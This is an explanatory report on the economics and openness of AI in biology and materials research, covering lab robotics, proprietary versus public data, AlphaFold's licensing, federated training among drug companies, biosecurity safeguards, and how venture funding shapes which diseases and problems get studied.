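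Medra, a San Francisco startup, uses robot arms with cameras to operate standard laboratory instruments. If this works reliably, a laboratory could automate more of its work without replacing its equipment. A convincing test would measure how many experiments the arms complete without help and how closely their results match a skilled technician's.

### What carries over from factories and homes

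Investors have put far more money into general-purpose robots than into laboratory robots. Figure, Physical Intelligence and Skild AI raised a combined total of about $3 billion between September 2025 and January 2026, and Generalist raised another $400 million in June, tbreak reports. Automata and the Chinese laboratory robotics firm MegaRobo raised a combined $245 million in 2026. This comparison leaves out companies such as Lila, which build robotic laboratories but also spend their money on models and scientists.

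Some of the larger investment can still help laboratories. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers train the company's models on their own data and run them on their own robots. A laboratory company could use it to teach a robot to open tubes or load instruments without first collecting thousands of hours of general data.

Skills can also transfer between robots. Ai and colleagues' model learned to fold shirts on small, light arms and then folded them on much larger industrial arms without further training. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators trying the task on the larger robot for the first time. A laboratory might therefore be able to record demonstrations on cheap arms before buying expensive ones.

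A robot can learn to grip a bottle from recordings made in kitchens and warehouses, but not to keep a sample sterile or notice that a reaction has gone wrong. A laboratory robotics startup still has to collect examples of those lab skills itself, and it needs scientists to label them.

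## Who gets to use the data and the models?

Anyone can run most published AI models for biology, but companies keep some of the strongest recent ones private. Both open and private models depend on public data. Companies add their own data, and if they keep it secret, rivals may have to repeat the work and outsiders cannot easily check the companies' claims.

### Why companies hesitate to share

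Any number of scientists can train models on the same dataset without using it up. Once somebody has paid for the measurements, sharing them with another company costs almost nothing. A dataset therefore does the most good when everyone has it, but a company that gives its data away may never recover what it spent.

Suppose a dataset costs $30 million, the amount Tahoe Therapeutics raised to produce its billion cells, and six drug companies could each earn $10 million by using it. The data would be worth $60 million in total, but no single company would pay $30 million to earn $10 million. If all six split the cost equally, each would gain $5 million. Each would gain more by letting the other five pay, so the deal may never happen. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives a similar reason for the OpenAI Foundation's decision to support more than $125 million in grants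 for public datasets. It argues that some valuable data may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to fund them.

One solution is to keep the data secret. If a company could earn $50 million as the only owner of the data, it would spend the $30 million and make a profit. Tahoe's plan to share its billion-cell dataset with a single partner fits this reasoning. Some data, such as patients' medical records, have to stay private for reasons unrelated to profit.

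But the other five companies have to do without the data or spend $30 million each to reproduce it. If all five reproduce it, the six companies will have spent $180 million on the same measurements, and none of them will have the data to itself.

Drug companies probably repeat each other's failures in this way. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, and scientific papers contain only a small fraction of what the developers learned. One of the OpenAI Foundation's grants goes to CTD Commons, which will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed or shelved drugs. These files cover animal toxicology and manufacturing, and include correspondence with the US drug regulator. Failed drugs are a sensible place to start, because an owner that has given up on a drug loses less by sharing its file.

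Secrecy also prevents other researchers from building on the work. Meta released its ESM-2 protein models, and Epoch AI found 58 models that researchers made by training ESM-2 further. If Meta had kept ESM-2 private, those researchers would have needed another starting point.

### The public data under private models

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured protein structures, is the most widely used source of training data in Epoch's survey. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch could identify, 159 used it. UniProt, a database of protein sequences, came second with 93 models, and ChEMBL, a database of small molecules, came third with 69.

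That puts the Protein Data Bank's direct share at 16%, far below Bessemer's figure of nearly 63% for the two main protein databases together. Bessemer probably counted a narrower set of models. Epoch's count also understates the Protein Data Bank's influence, because a model built on AlphaFold 2 benefits from the archive even if its developers never download a structure.

The archive holds more than 240,000 structures, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Replacing them would cost $24 billion, at an assumed average of $100,000 each for salaries, equipment and failed attempts. That is more than twice the $11 billion that the main biology and materials startups have raised since 2024. Even at $50,000 each, replacing the structures would cost more than these startups have raised.

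Startups can use the archive for free, though none could have paid for it. Isomorphic Labs trains its private models partly on public data, its director of machine learning told Scientific American (*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*). The company also uses synthetic data and tries to license more data from other organizations.

Companies want more structures because the public archive has few of the kind that drug designers need. Only about 10,600 of the archive's structures, or 4%, contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have measured many more such structures over the decades and kept them confidential.

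Public projects are trying to fill this gap, but slowly. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that OpenBind released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, along with an open model, in August 2026. Five drug companies recently trained a model on more than 20,000 of their private structures, about 28 times as many.

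### AlphaFold, from open to closed

Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule such as a drug, which makes it much more valuable commercially. DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, so scientists could use it only through a website.

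Many scientists objected that they could not check AlphaFold 3's results. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes a protest letter to *Nature*, and GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it. Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the letter, told GEN that within an hour of the paper's publication, biologists were emailing each other to complain that they could not test or reproduce its claims. After the first 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

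Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024, with restrictions. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and they had to request them, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The code is of little use without the weights. The ban on commercial use also covers the model's predictions, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), so a drug company cannot simply ask a university to run the model for it.

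DeepMind had said that offering AlphaFold3 only through a website balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest biosecurity as a reason, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from ASBMB, a society of biochemists. The eventual license fits the commercial explanation better, because allowing university use but excluding drug companies protects Isomorphic's business more than it prevents misuse.

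Rivals soon released similar models despite the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, before AlphaFold 3's code was out, and researchers at MIT followed with Boltz. In one common test, a model must place a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position on a protein. According to Apheris, AlphaFold 3 succeeds more than 75% of the time, and Chai-1 and Boltz-2 perform comparably by their developers' accounts. Boltz-2 can also predict how tightly a molecule binds.

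Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that in October 2025 a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies may also use. The OpenFold Consortium published the model's training data, weights and code in March 2026. Other groups can now retrain the model without certain proteins and check whether it still predicts them correctly, which helps to show whether it can predict unfamiliar proteins or has only memorized its training data. The consortium says OpenFold3 competes with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks, though it still has difficulty with antibodies.

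It therefore took 17 months to produce OpenFold3, and another five to make it fully reproducible. By then Isomorphic had moved on.

| Model | Released | What outsiders received | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Code and weights | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Website | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | Nov 2024 | Code; weights on request for academics | No |
| Boltz-2 | 2025 | Open-source model | Yes |
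| OpenFold3 | Oct 2025 to Mar 2026 | Code and weights, then training data | Yes |
| Isomorphic's engine | Feb 2026 | 27-page report | Isomorphic and its partners only |

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a drug design engine that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a public test, those least like the training data. On 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and targets, the engine made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. The second ratio is so large partly because Boltz-2 rarely succeeded. Its success rate was at most about 5%, since 19.8 times that rate cannot exceed 100%.

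AlQuraishi told Scientific American that the engine was a major advance, but said "we know nothing of the details." Isomorphic ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them. In one test, the engine received only the sequence of the protein cereblon and located a hidden pocket that another group had recently discovered by experiment. That is impressive if the engine's training data contained nothing similar, but readers have to rely on the company's account.

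A company can let others check its results without revealing its methods. In CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy, entrants predict structures that the organizers have not yet published. Isomorphic could keep its engine secret and still enter such a contest. OpenADMET, another project with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, will run blind contests on predicting how drugs move through the body.

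Scientists disagree about whether open projects can catch up this time. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders don't know how much those data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that they were essential, because his team is still improving its models with public data. If Corso is right, open projects mainly need better methods, which may take longer to work out than they did for AlphaFold 3 because Isomorphic's report gives few details of how the engine works. If private data were essential, open projects will also need access to similar data.

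### Training together without pooling data

Federated learning lets several companies train one model while each keeps its data on its own computers. The AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies run by the Berlin company Apheris, uses this method. Its first project began with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in March 2025, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

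Each company starts with the same copy of OpenFold3 and trains it on its own structures, which changes the weights slightly. It then sends the weights, but not the structures, to a central computer that combines them. In the simplest version of federated learning, the computer takes an average:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + ... + n₅w₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + ... + n₅)

Here *w₁* is one weight in the first company's copy and *n₁* is the number of structures that company used. Suppose there are only two companies, one with 6,000 structures and a weight of 0.40, and the other with 2,000 structures and a weight of 0.80. The combined weight is 0.50, closer to the value from the company with more data. Every company then receives the combined model and trains it again.

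The five companies finished in less than ten weeks. Apheris says their 20,000 structures roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. The model beat the best public model by 10 to 11 percentage points on 1,056 private structures left out of training. It also beat every model trained on one company's data alone, which gives a company with plenty of data a good reason to take part.

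Apheris sells the technology, and the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. Training on a company's past projects gives a model an advantage on that company's other projects, so the lead could be smaller on a disease that none of the five has studied. The result still suggests that del Alamo was right to ask about private data.

A model's weights can also reveal some of its training data, because models sometimes memorize examples. Apheris tests for such leaks by attacking the finished models. It also lets each company decide which computations may run on its data.

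The participating companies own the finished model, so their cooperation reduces duplicated work among members but does not help universities or startups outside the group. It may also increase the advantage that large drug companies already have. Four companies are now training a second model, which will predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins.

Eli Lilly offers smaller companies a different deal through TuneLab, which it launched in September 2025. Biotech companies can use drug discovery models that Lilly trained on its own experiments. In return, they let Lilly train the models on their data, also through federated learning. A startup with a few hundred measured compounds gets predictions it could not produce alone, but it helps improve the models of a much larger potential competitor.

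Other companies publish data but restrict their use. Xaira's X-Atlas/Orion dataset, like the model AlphaFold 3, is free only for non-commercial work. That excludes small startups, which can least afford to make such data themselves.

### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Delayed release is a third option, and the largest project to use it is the Virtual Biology Initiative. Biohub started it in April 2026 to produce open data for models of cell response. On October 7 Biohub announced new partners and a total commitment of $1.8 billion. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) lists the contributions:

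| Contributor | Amount | What it covers | New in October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for measurement technology, $100 million for outside research | No, announced in April |
| US Department of Energy | over $500 million | Five years of measurement, modeling and computing | Yes |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | over $500 million | Datasets that already exist | No, past spending |
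| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta | $300 million in total | New technology and datasets | Yes |

The October announcement therefore added about $800 million, less than half of the $1.8 billion headline figure. More than a quarter of that figure is money the government had already spent. NIH (2026) describes its part as bringing together existing datasets, infrastructure and research programs, and does not give a new dollar amount. Biohub will help convert the NIH data to a common format, which will make the data more useful but will not add measurements.

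The rest is not all cash either, according to pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026). The Department of Energy is contributing through its AI program, the Genesis Mission, and its share will draw on supercomputers, X-ray and neutron sources, powerful electron microscopes and autonomous labs at the national laboratories. Some of the $500 million is probably time on machines the department already runs. That time is still valuable, since few biologists could otherwise afford it.

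Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, says that today's datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, while an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. Measuring a billion cells with current kits would cost about $12.7 million in materials, so the initiative can easily afford to measure several billion. A trillion cells would cost about $12.7 billion, seven times the initiative's total funding. The initiative can reach a trillion only if measurement becomes far cheaper, which helps explain why Biohub is putting so much of its own money into new technology.

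Rives told Axios that companies that fund the work will have exclusive access to the data for a year before it opens to everyone (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). "We have to have some incentive for commercial players," he said. The head start applies to data that the companies helped to develop, according to *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (朱, 2026). Rives says the government-funded work will carry no such restriction (KSL, *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*).

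This arrangement looks reasonable for the public. If a dataset stays equally useful for five years, everyone else loses a fifth of its value to a one-year delay, and without the companies' money the data might not exist. The delay matters more to direct competitors, because the partners could use the year to train models and file patents on what they find.

### Why Isomorphic and Meta pay for open data

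Isomorphic helps pay for open data but keeps its best model closed. Its president, Max Jaderberg, says the task requires more data than any single organization can produce today. Isomorphic also earns its money from drugs and partnerships, so it can give up exclusive rights to cell data as long as its models and drug candidates stay private. It may even gain an advantage if everyone has the same data, because it expects to use them better than its rivals.

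The price is also low for Isomorphic. The three companies have not disclosed how they divided the $300 million, but even the whole amount would be less than 4% of the $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised. For its share, Isomorphic gets early access to the jointly funded data and can later use everything else the initiative releases.

Meta's motive is less obvious because it does not develop drugs, though it has built AI models, including the early ESM protein models. Zuckerberg runs Meta and co-founded Biohub, so his interest in the project may matter more than any expected profit.

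Startups whose main asset is cell data have more to lose. Biohub expects the first new dataset in about a year, and a commercial partner's year of exclusive access would end around late 2028. Companies such as Tahoe have until then to turn their data into drugs, models or contracts. Jin Xin of BGI Research, a Chinese genomics institute, expects open data to make it easier for new companies to enter the field. In an interview with the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, he said competition could then shift from owning data to producing good data, testing predictions and running clinical trials.

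### Openness and protection against misuse

A model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus, so openness can carry a risk. Epoch AI checked how widely developers share their biology models and what they do to prevent misuse:

| | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Code to run the model is public | 58% |
| Training data are public | 46% |
| Training code is public | 28% |
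| Weights are public | 23% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

About 95% of general-purpose frontier language models have some safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other biology models (about 17 models). Frontier language models make up over half of all the models with safeguards.

Many of the other 98.6% of models do harmless jobs, such as predicting whether a drug will dissolve. Epoch relied on what the developers had published and did not test whether the safeguards work. But the survey includes models that could plausibly do harm, and at least 38 were trained on a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

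Private control makes some safeguards possible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who keeps making them. Anthropic similarly withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5. Among models with safeguards, nearly all frontier language models filter requests or answers, but only 6% of biology models do.

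Developers who release their weights have to rely on weaker measures. The training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excludes sequences from certain viruses and other pathogens. Anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model further on the missing sequences, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Outsiders have to trust the owner of a private model. They cannot test Isomorphic's engine, for example, for accuracy or dangerous abilities. A company that never publishes a model also has no paper in which to describe its safeguards. Independent researchers can search an open model for dangerous abilities and warn others, but people who want to misuse the model can do the same search.

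Limited access is one compromise. Epoch publishes its database but shares the details of each model's safeguards only with people who have a legitimate reason to see them. A company could let independent experts test a private model on similar terms and publish their conclusions. In biology, only 2.3% of the models in the survey have a documented test for dangerous abilities by anyone, including the developer. About nine of those tested models are not frontier language models.

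## Does venture funding change which problems are studied?

Venture funding probably steers research toward problems with early returns and ready buyers, but most of the careful evidence predates the AI boom. Recent examples from AI startups fit this pattern. In 2026, most of the money for AI drug companies went to those working on cancer or immune diseases, and one of the best-funded materials startups switched from carbon capture to chips. Abundant data and existing markets also draw companies to such problems, so investors are not the only possible cause.

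### Why investors prefer early payoffs

Investors compare payoffs that arrive at different times by calculating what each is worth today:

present value = V / (1 + r)^t

*V* is the payoff, *t* is the number of years until it arrives, and *r* is the yearly return the investor requires. Venture firms need a high *r* because most of their companies fail. If *r* is 20%, a $1 billion payoff is worth about $402 million today if it arrives in five years and $112 million if it arrives in twelve.

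| Required return | $1 billion in 5 years | $1 billion in 12 years | How many times larger the later payoff must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $784 million | $557 million | 1.4 |
| 10% | $621 million | $319 million | 1.9 |
| 20% | $402 million | $112 million | 3.6 |

A foundation that accepts a 5% annual return would wait an extra seven years for a payoff 1.4 times as large, while a venture firm would want one 3.6 times as large. Venture firms will therefore turn down many slow projects that a more patient funder would consider worthwhile.

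The formula favors software, which a company can sell within months, and materials that manufacturers already want to buy. It works against drugs that prevent disease, because their trials take many years, and against products such as carbon capture materials, whose sales may depend on future climate policy.

Venture firms can shorten the wait by selling their shares early. Suppose a drug will be worth $1 billion in twelve years, and a drug company buys the startup after five. If the drug company requires a 10% return, it could pay up to $513 million. That sale is worth $206 million to the venture investors today, nearly twice the $112 million that waiting the full twelve years is worth to them. A slow project can therefore still attract venture money if a more patient buyer is likely to acquire the startup. Startups thus have a good reason to pick diseases that large drug companies care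 about.

### What studies of venture capital found

In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, Kortum and Lerner (2000) compared patenting in 20 US industries over three decades. Because venture firms may go where the good ideas already are, they used a 1979 policy change that brought much more money into venture funds. Industries with more venture activity patented significantly more. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital equaled less than 3% of corporate research spending but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. SSTI, a US innovation policy group, points out that by that estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research.

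These results suggest that venture money leads to inventions that would not otherwise have happened. But patent counts don't show which problems people worked on or gave up, and startups may patent more readily than large companies. The venture industry of the 1980s also had no funding round close to the size of Isomorphic's $5 billion round.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) describe venture investing as a series of experiments. Investors put in a little money, see what happens, and then continue or give up. This works best for ideas whose first test is cheap and informative.

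*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when technologies such as cloud computing made some kinds of company much cheaper to start, investors gave small amounts to more startups, with less oversight, and abandoned more of them. Innovation shifted toward ideas whose promise could be shown quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less.

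AI may be having a similar effect on biology. A startup can now design proteins cheaply and learn within weeks whether they bind to a target, but finding out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease takes much longer. If investors behave as they did with cloud computing, problems that are quick and cheap to test will take a larger share of funding. But some investors will still pay for expensive first experiments, as Periodic Labs' $300 million seed round shows. Complex technologies can also receive more money than before even if their share of funding falls.

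In a 2020 review of the wider evidence, Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued that only a narrow band of technologies suits venture investors, and that a small number of firms decide where much of the money goes. The second concern is more relevant to AI for science because its funding is concentrated in a few large rounds. Lerner and Nanda drew their argument from earlier research and did not estimate what the projects that went unfunded would have been worth.

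### Cancer trials and the cost of waiting

The best evidence on long-term research comes from cancer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined clinical trials from 1973 to 2011. A cancer trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so it takes more time if the patients would have survived for years anyway. For example, a private company paid for a trial in advanced prostate cancer that took 3 years, while the National Cancer Institute paid for one in early prostate cancer that took 18.

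The same pattern appeared across all the trials in the dataset. The dataset included nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survive five years. It included just over 6,000 trials for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long, and fewer than 500 trials that aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether fewer scientific opportunities could explain why early cancers get less research. They looked at cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a change in a blood test. Trials for these cancers can be short even when patients live a long time, and among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. Long waits also discouraged private research more than public research, which suggests that companies are less patient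 than society would want.

Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each. The estimate assumes that extra research on long-survival cancers would have produced benefits at a similar rate, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

Patents may explain part of the gap. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. An 18-year trial would leave at most two years of protected sales, while a 3-year trial could leave 17. Venture capitalists interviewed for the study also mentioned this problem. The data don't show how much of the gap is due to patents rather than impatience. Most of the trials also did not involve venture-backed companies.

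The study suggests that AI startups will do little for disease prevention by designing drugs faster, because saving a year of laboratory work barely shortens a project with an 18-year trial. A model that found reliable early signs that a drug works could help much more, if regulators accepted them.

### How existing data steer research

Researchers often search where data already exist, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because they can see there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that accurate data can make even sensible people miss the best discoveries.

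Suppose there are five unexplored projects. Each has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth $5 million a year and a 20% chance of being worth $10 million a year. Five teams each choose one project a year for two years. Everyone sees the first year's results, and teams that choose the same project each earn its full value.

With no information in advance, the teams spread out and try all five projects in the first year. In the second year they all switch to the best one. Each team earns about $11 million on average over the two years, and the group finds a $10 million project 67% of the time.

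Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth $5 million. A team that chooses it in both years earns $10 million. A team that explores alone averages $3 million in the first year and $6 million in the second, when it can fall back on the known project, for a total of $9 million. Every team therefore chooses the known project, and nobody discovers anything better. Each team earns about $1 million less than it would have without the information.

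People behaved in much the same way in an online experiment. Revealing a medium-value project cut players' total winnings by 5% and their chance of finding the best project by 56%. Revealing a low-value project made no significant difference, and revealing a high-value one helped.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterward than if their early results had all been poor. Finding such a gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. Diseases with promising early genes might differ in other ways, so the researchers also used a second method, based on the overlap between human and mouse genes, and it confirmed the finding. Scientists tend to study shared genes first because they can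 experiment on mice, which makes the early results partly a matter of luck.

The effect was weaker where competition was stronger. Startups compete for patents and keep much of their data private, so they have more reason to explore than the teams in the example. But competition can also discourage ambitious research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but also helps rivals replace each new product sooner. In the model, a little automation makes companies more ambitious. Under some conditions, further automation makes them pursue small improvements instead, because a breakthrough no longer earns money for long enough. The result is theoretical, and the model does not predict when real companies would reach that point.

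Data can also lead companies to the wrong targets. Matteo Tranchero found that surveys linking genetic variants to diseases led drug companies to invest more, but that about a third of the money went to false leads. Companies that knew little about the disease reacted most strongly and made this mistake most often. An AI startup with excellent programmers and few biologists could easily make the same mistake.

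### Do AI tools narrow science?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. The study applied a language model to titles and abstracts to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

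To measure the range of topics, the study turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers that places papers on similar subjects close together. Comparing batches of papers showed that AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, a sign that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work.

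Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, and how much they used it had almost no relationship with a topic's funding priority. If that also holds for startups, paying for new datasets may change the direction of research more than paying for more models.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole shrank by 4.63%. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if they came on top of other research, science could cover more ground than before.
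- Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may be more likely to use AI. The gap in productivity remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.
- Most of the period predates both large language models and the venture boom.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that used other methods were about as varied in topic as papers that reported no method, so the narrowing seems to be particular to AI and not just a result of specialized methods suiting some topics better than others.

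A study of more recent papers, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), found little change. It compared 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as diverse. Computer science narrowed, but the trend began long before ChatGPT. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that apparent change came from journals standardizing their formats, and it disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. The study looked for effects of language models on whole fields, so it could easily miss a narrowing among the small share of papers that use specialized AI.

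### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 is a useful test because it suddenly gave scientists free predictions of protein structures that nobody had measured. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) compared research on these proteins with research on proteins that already had a measured structure. Basic research on the newly predicted proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Some of them had been neglected because they were impractical to study by experiment, not because scientists lacked interest, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*.

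Hill and Stein found no evidence that early drug development was shifting toward the same proteins, though their data end in 2024 and such projects take years. The discounting formula would also predict a delay, since a drug against a poorly understood protein is likely to take a long time to develop.

Evidence on laboratory measurements is less consistent. Mohnen's group found that laboratories shifted toward known proteins in new shapes. However, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that AlphaFold 2 users submitted over 40% more novel structures. DeepMind supported that study, but the researchers kept control of the method and the report. Both findings could be correct, because laboratories that already work on unusual proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold.

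Better data don't guarantee that scientists will use them. Modern experiments often measure nearly every gene at once, but researchers tend to leave out the little-studied ones when they write up their results, according to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*.

### Which diseases attract the money

Cure (2026), an organization that follows health startups, lists 36 funding rounds of at least $10 million for AI drug discovery from January to October 2026. They total about $5.6 billion. The table groups them by the diseases Cure names, so a company that works on several kinds of disease appears in several rows.

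| Disease area | Rounds | Total size of those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12 | $3.9 billion |
| Immune and inflammatory disease | 9 | $4.2 billion |
| Brain and nerve disease | 5 | $0.3 billion |
| Obesity and other metabolic disease | 4 | $0.4 billion |
| Infections | 2 | $0.08 billion |
| Tropical diseases | 0 | — |
| Tools and services, or no disease named | 14 | $0.7 billion |

Companies that name cancer or immune disease raised 84% of the money, or 74% without Isomorphic's $2.1 billion. These figures are based on which diseases the companies name and don't measure how they divide their budgets. A round counts toward cancer even if the company only plans to expand into it.

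Small molecules appear about as often as antibodies and other proteins. A few companies take a different approach. Basecamp and Waypoint Bio, for example, want to reprogram a patient's cells inside the body.

Many of the companies have chosen targets that approved drugs already act on. Galux is designing proteins against HER2 and PD-L1, two well-known cancer targets. Anew Labs has a drug against IL-17, which existing psoriasis drugs block, and MindRank is testing a pill that acts on the same receptor as Ozempic. Known targets have plenty of data and a proven market, so both the streetlight effect and investors' preference for early payoffs could explain these choices. Among the exceptions, Topos Bio raised $10.5 million to work on proteins with no fixed shape, which drug designers have long found difficult.

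Antibiotics and drugs for tropical diseases are much less attractive to investors. Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for infections that resist older ones, and a patient usually takes it for only a week or two. Most people with tropical diseases can't pay high prices. An AI model could make these drugs cheaper to discover without increasing antibiotic sales or the amount that people with tropical diseases can pay.

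Two companies on the list work on infections. Generare, in Paris, raised $23 million to find new molecules in the genomes of microbes, and licenses them for uses including antimicrobials. Drug Farm raised $55 million and has a hepatitis B program, but its most advanced drug is for a rare genetic disorder. Scala Biodesign, which raised $16 million, sells software that customers can use to design vaccines. The list leaves out grants, nonprofits and rounds below $10 million, where more of this work may happen.

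The imbalance is large, but that does not prove venture funding caused it. Large drug companies also spend heavily on cancer, and Cure does not compare AI startups with other biotechs. Venture firms may be copying the drug industry's priorities more than setting their own.

### From carbon capture to chips

CuspAI shows more directly how demand can change a company's research. It started by looking for materials to capture carbon dioxide and purify water, then shifted toward chip materials over the year before its $450 million round. Its chief executive, Chad Edwards, says chipmakers are "frantically searching for new materials" (Prior, 2026, *Jeff Bezos-Backed CuspAI Raises $450M*). The company hopes to replace scarce metals such as ruthenium and iridium. AMD's venture arm invested in the round, and a director of AMD joined CuspAI's board.

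CuspAI's carbon capture research had also gone badly. CuspAI and researchers at Meta built a library of 300 trillion possible structures of a type that can absorb carbon dioxide, and narrowed it to 10 candidates. CuspAI managed to make only some of them, and none worked better than products already on the market. The company might therefore have moved away from carbon capture even without pressure from investors or customers.

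CuspAI hasn't completely abandoned its earlier interests. The Finnish chemicals company Kemira plans to make and test 20 structures from the same library that might remove long-lasting "forever chemicals" from water. This work, too, has a customer that can use the result.

Other materials startups have found the same market. Periodic sells models to semiconductor firms, and Discovered Materials wants to cool stacked chips. The AI boom has increased demand for chips, so some of the money invested in AI for science now pays for research that mainly benefits AI.

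### What drug company contracts do

Isomorphic signed its first drug discovery agreements, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024. It received $82.5 million upfront and could earn up to about $2.9 billion more, about 97% of the possible total, if it reaches agreed goals on drugs that the partners want. The companies did not name the targets, so outsiders can't tell how the contracts changed Isomorphic's choice of diseases.

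Isomorphic's partnerships may have widened the range of diseases it studies. Cure reports that the company's own programs focus on cancer and immune disease, while its partnered programs also cover other areas. The contracts have less influence than they did in 2024, because the upfront payments equal only about 1% of the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic has since raised. A smaller startup that depends on one partner for most of its income would find it much harder to say no to that partner.

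Pathos AI, a cancer company, is a clearer example of a contract changing a startup's direction. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb led its $237 million round and on the same day bought three years of exclusive use of Pathos's AI system for research on brain and nerve diseases. Pathos also agreed to pay $55 million over five years for data to support work on Alzheimer's disease. The deal took AI into a field with less venture funding, but other drug companies cannot use the system there for those three years.

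### Researchers who move to companies

Money can also change research by changing where scientists work. Stanford HAI's 2024 index reported that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from about 41% in 2011. Companies were therefore already hiring most new AI PhDs before the current boom, but the figures cover all areas of AI and don't measure how many researchers have since joined science startups.

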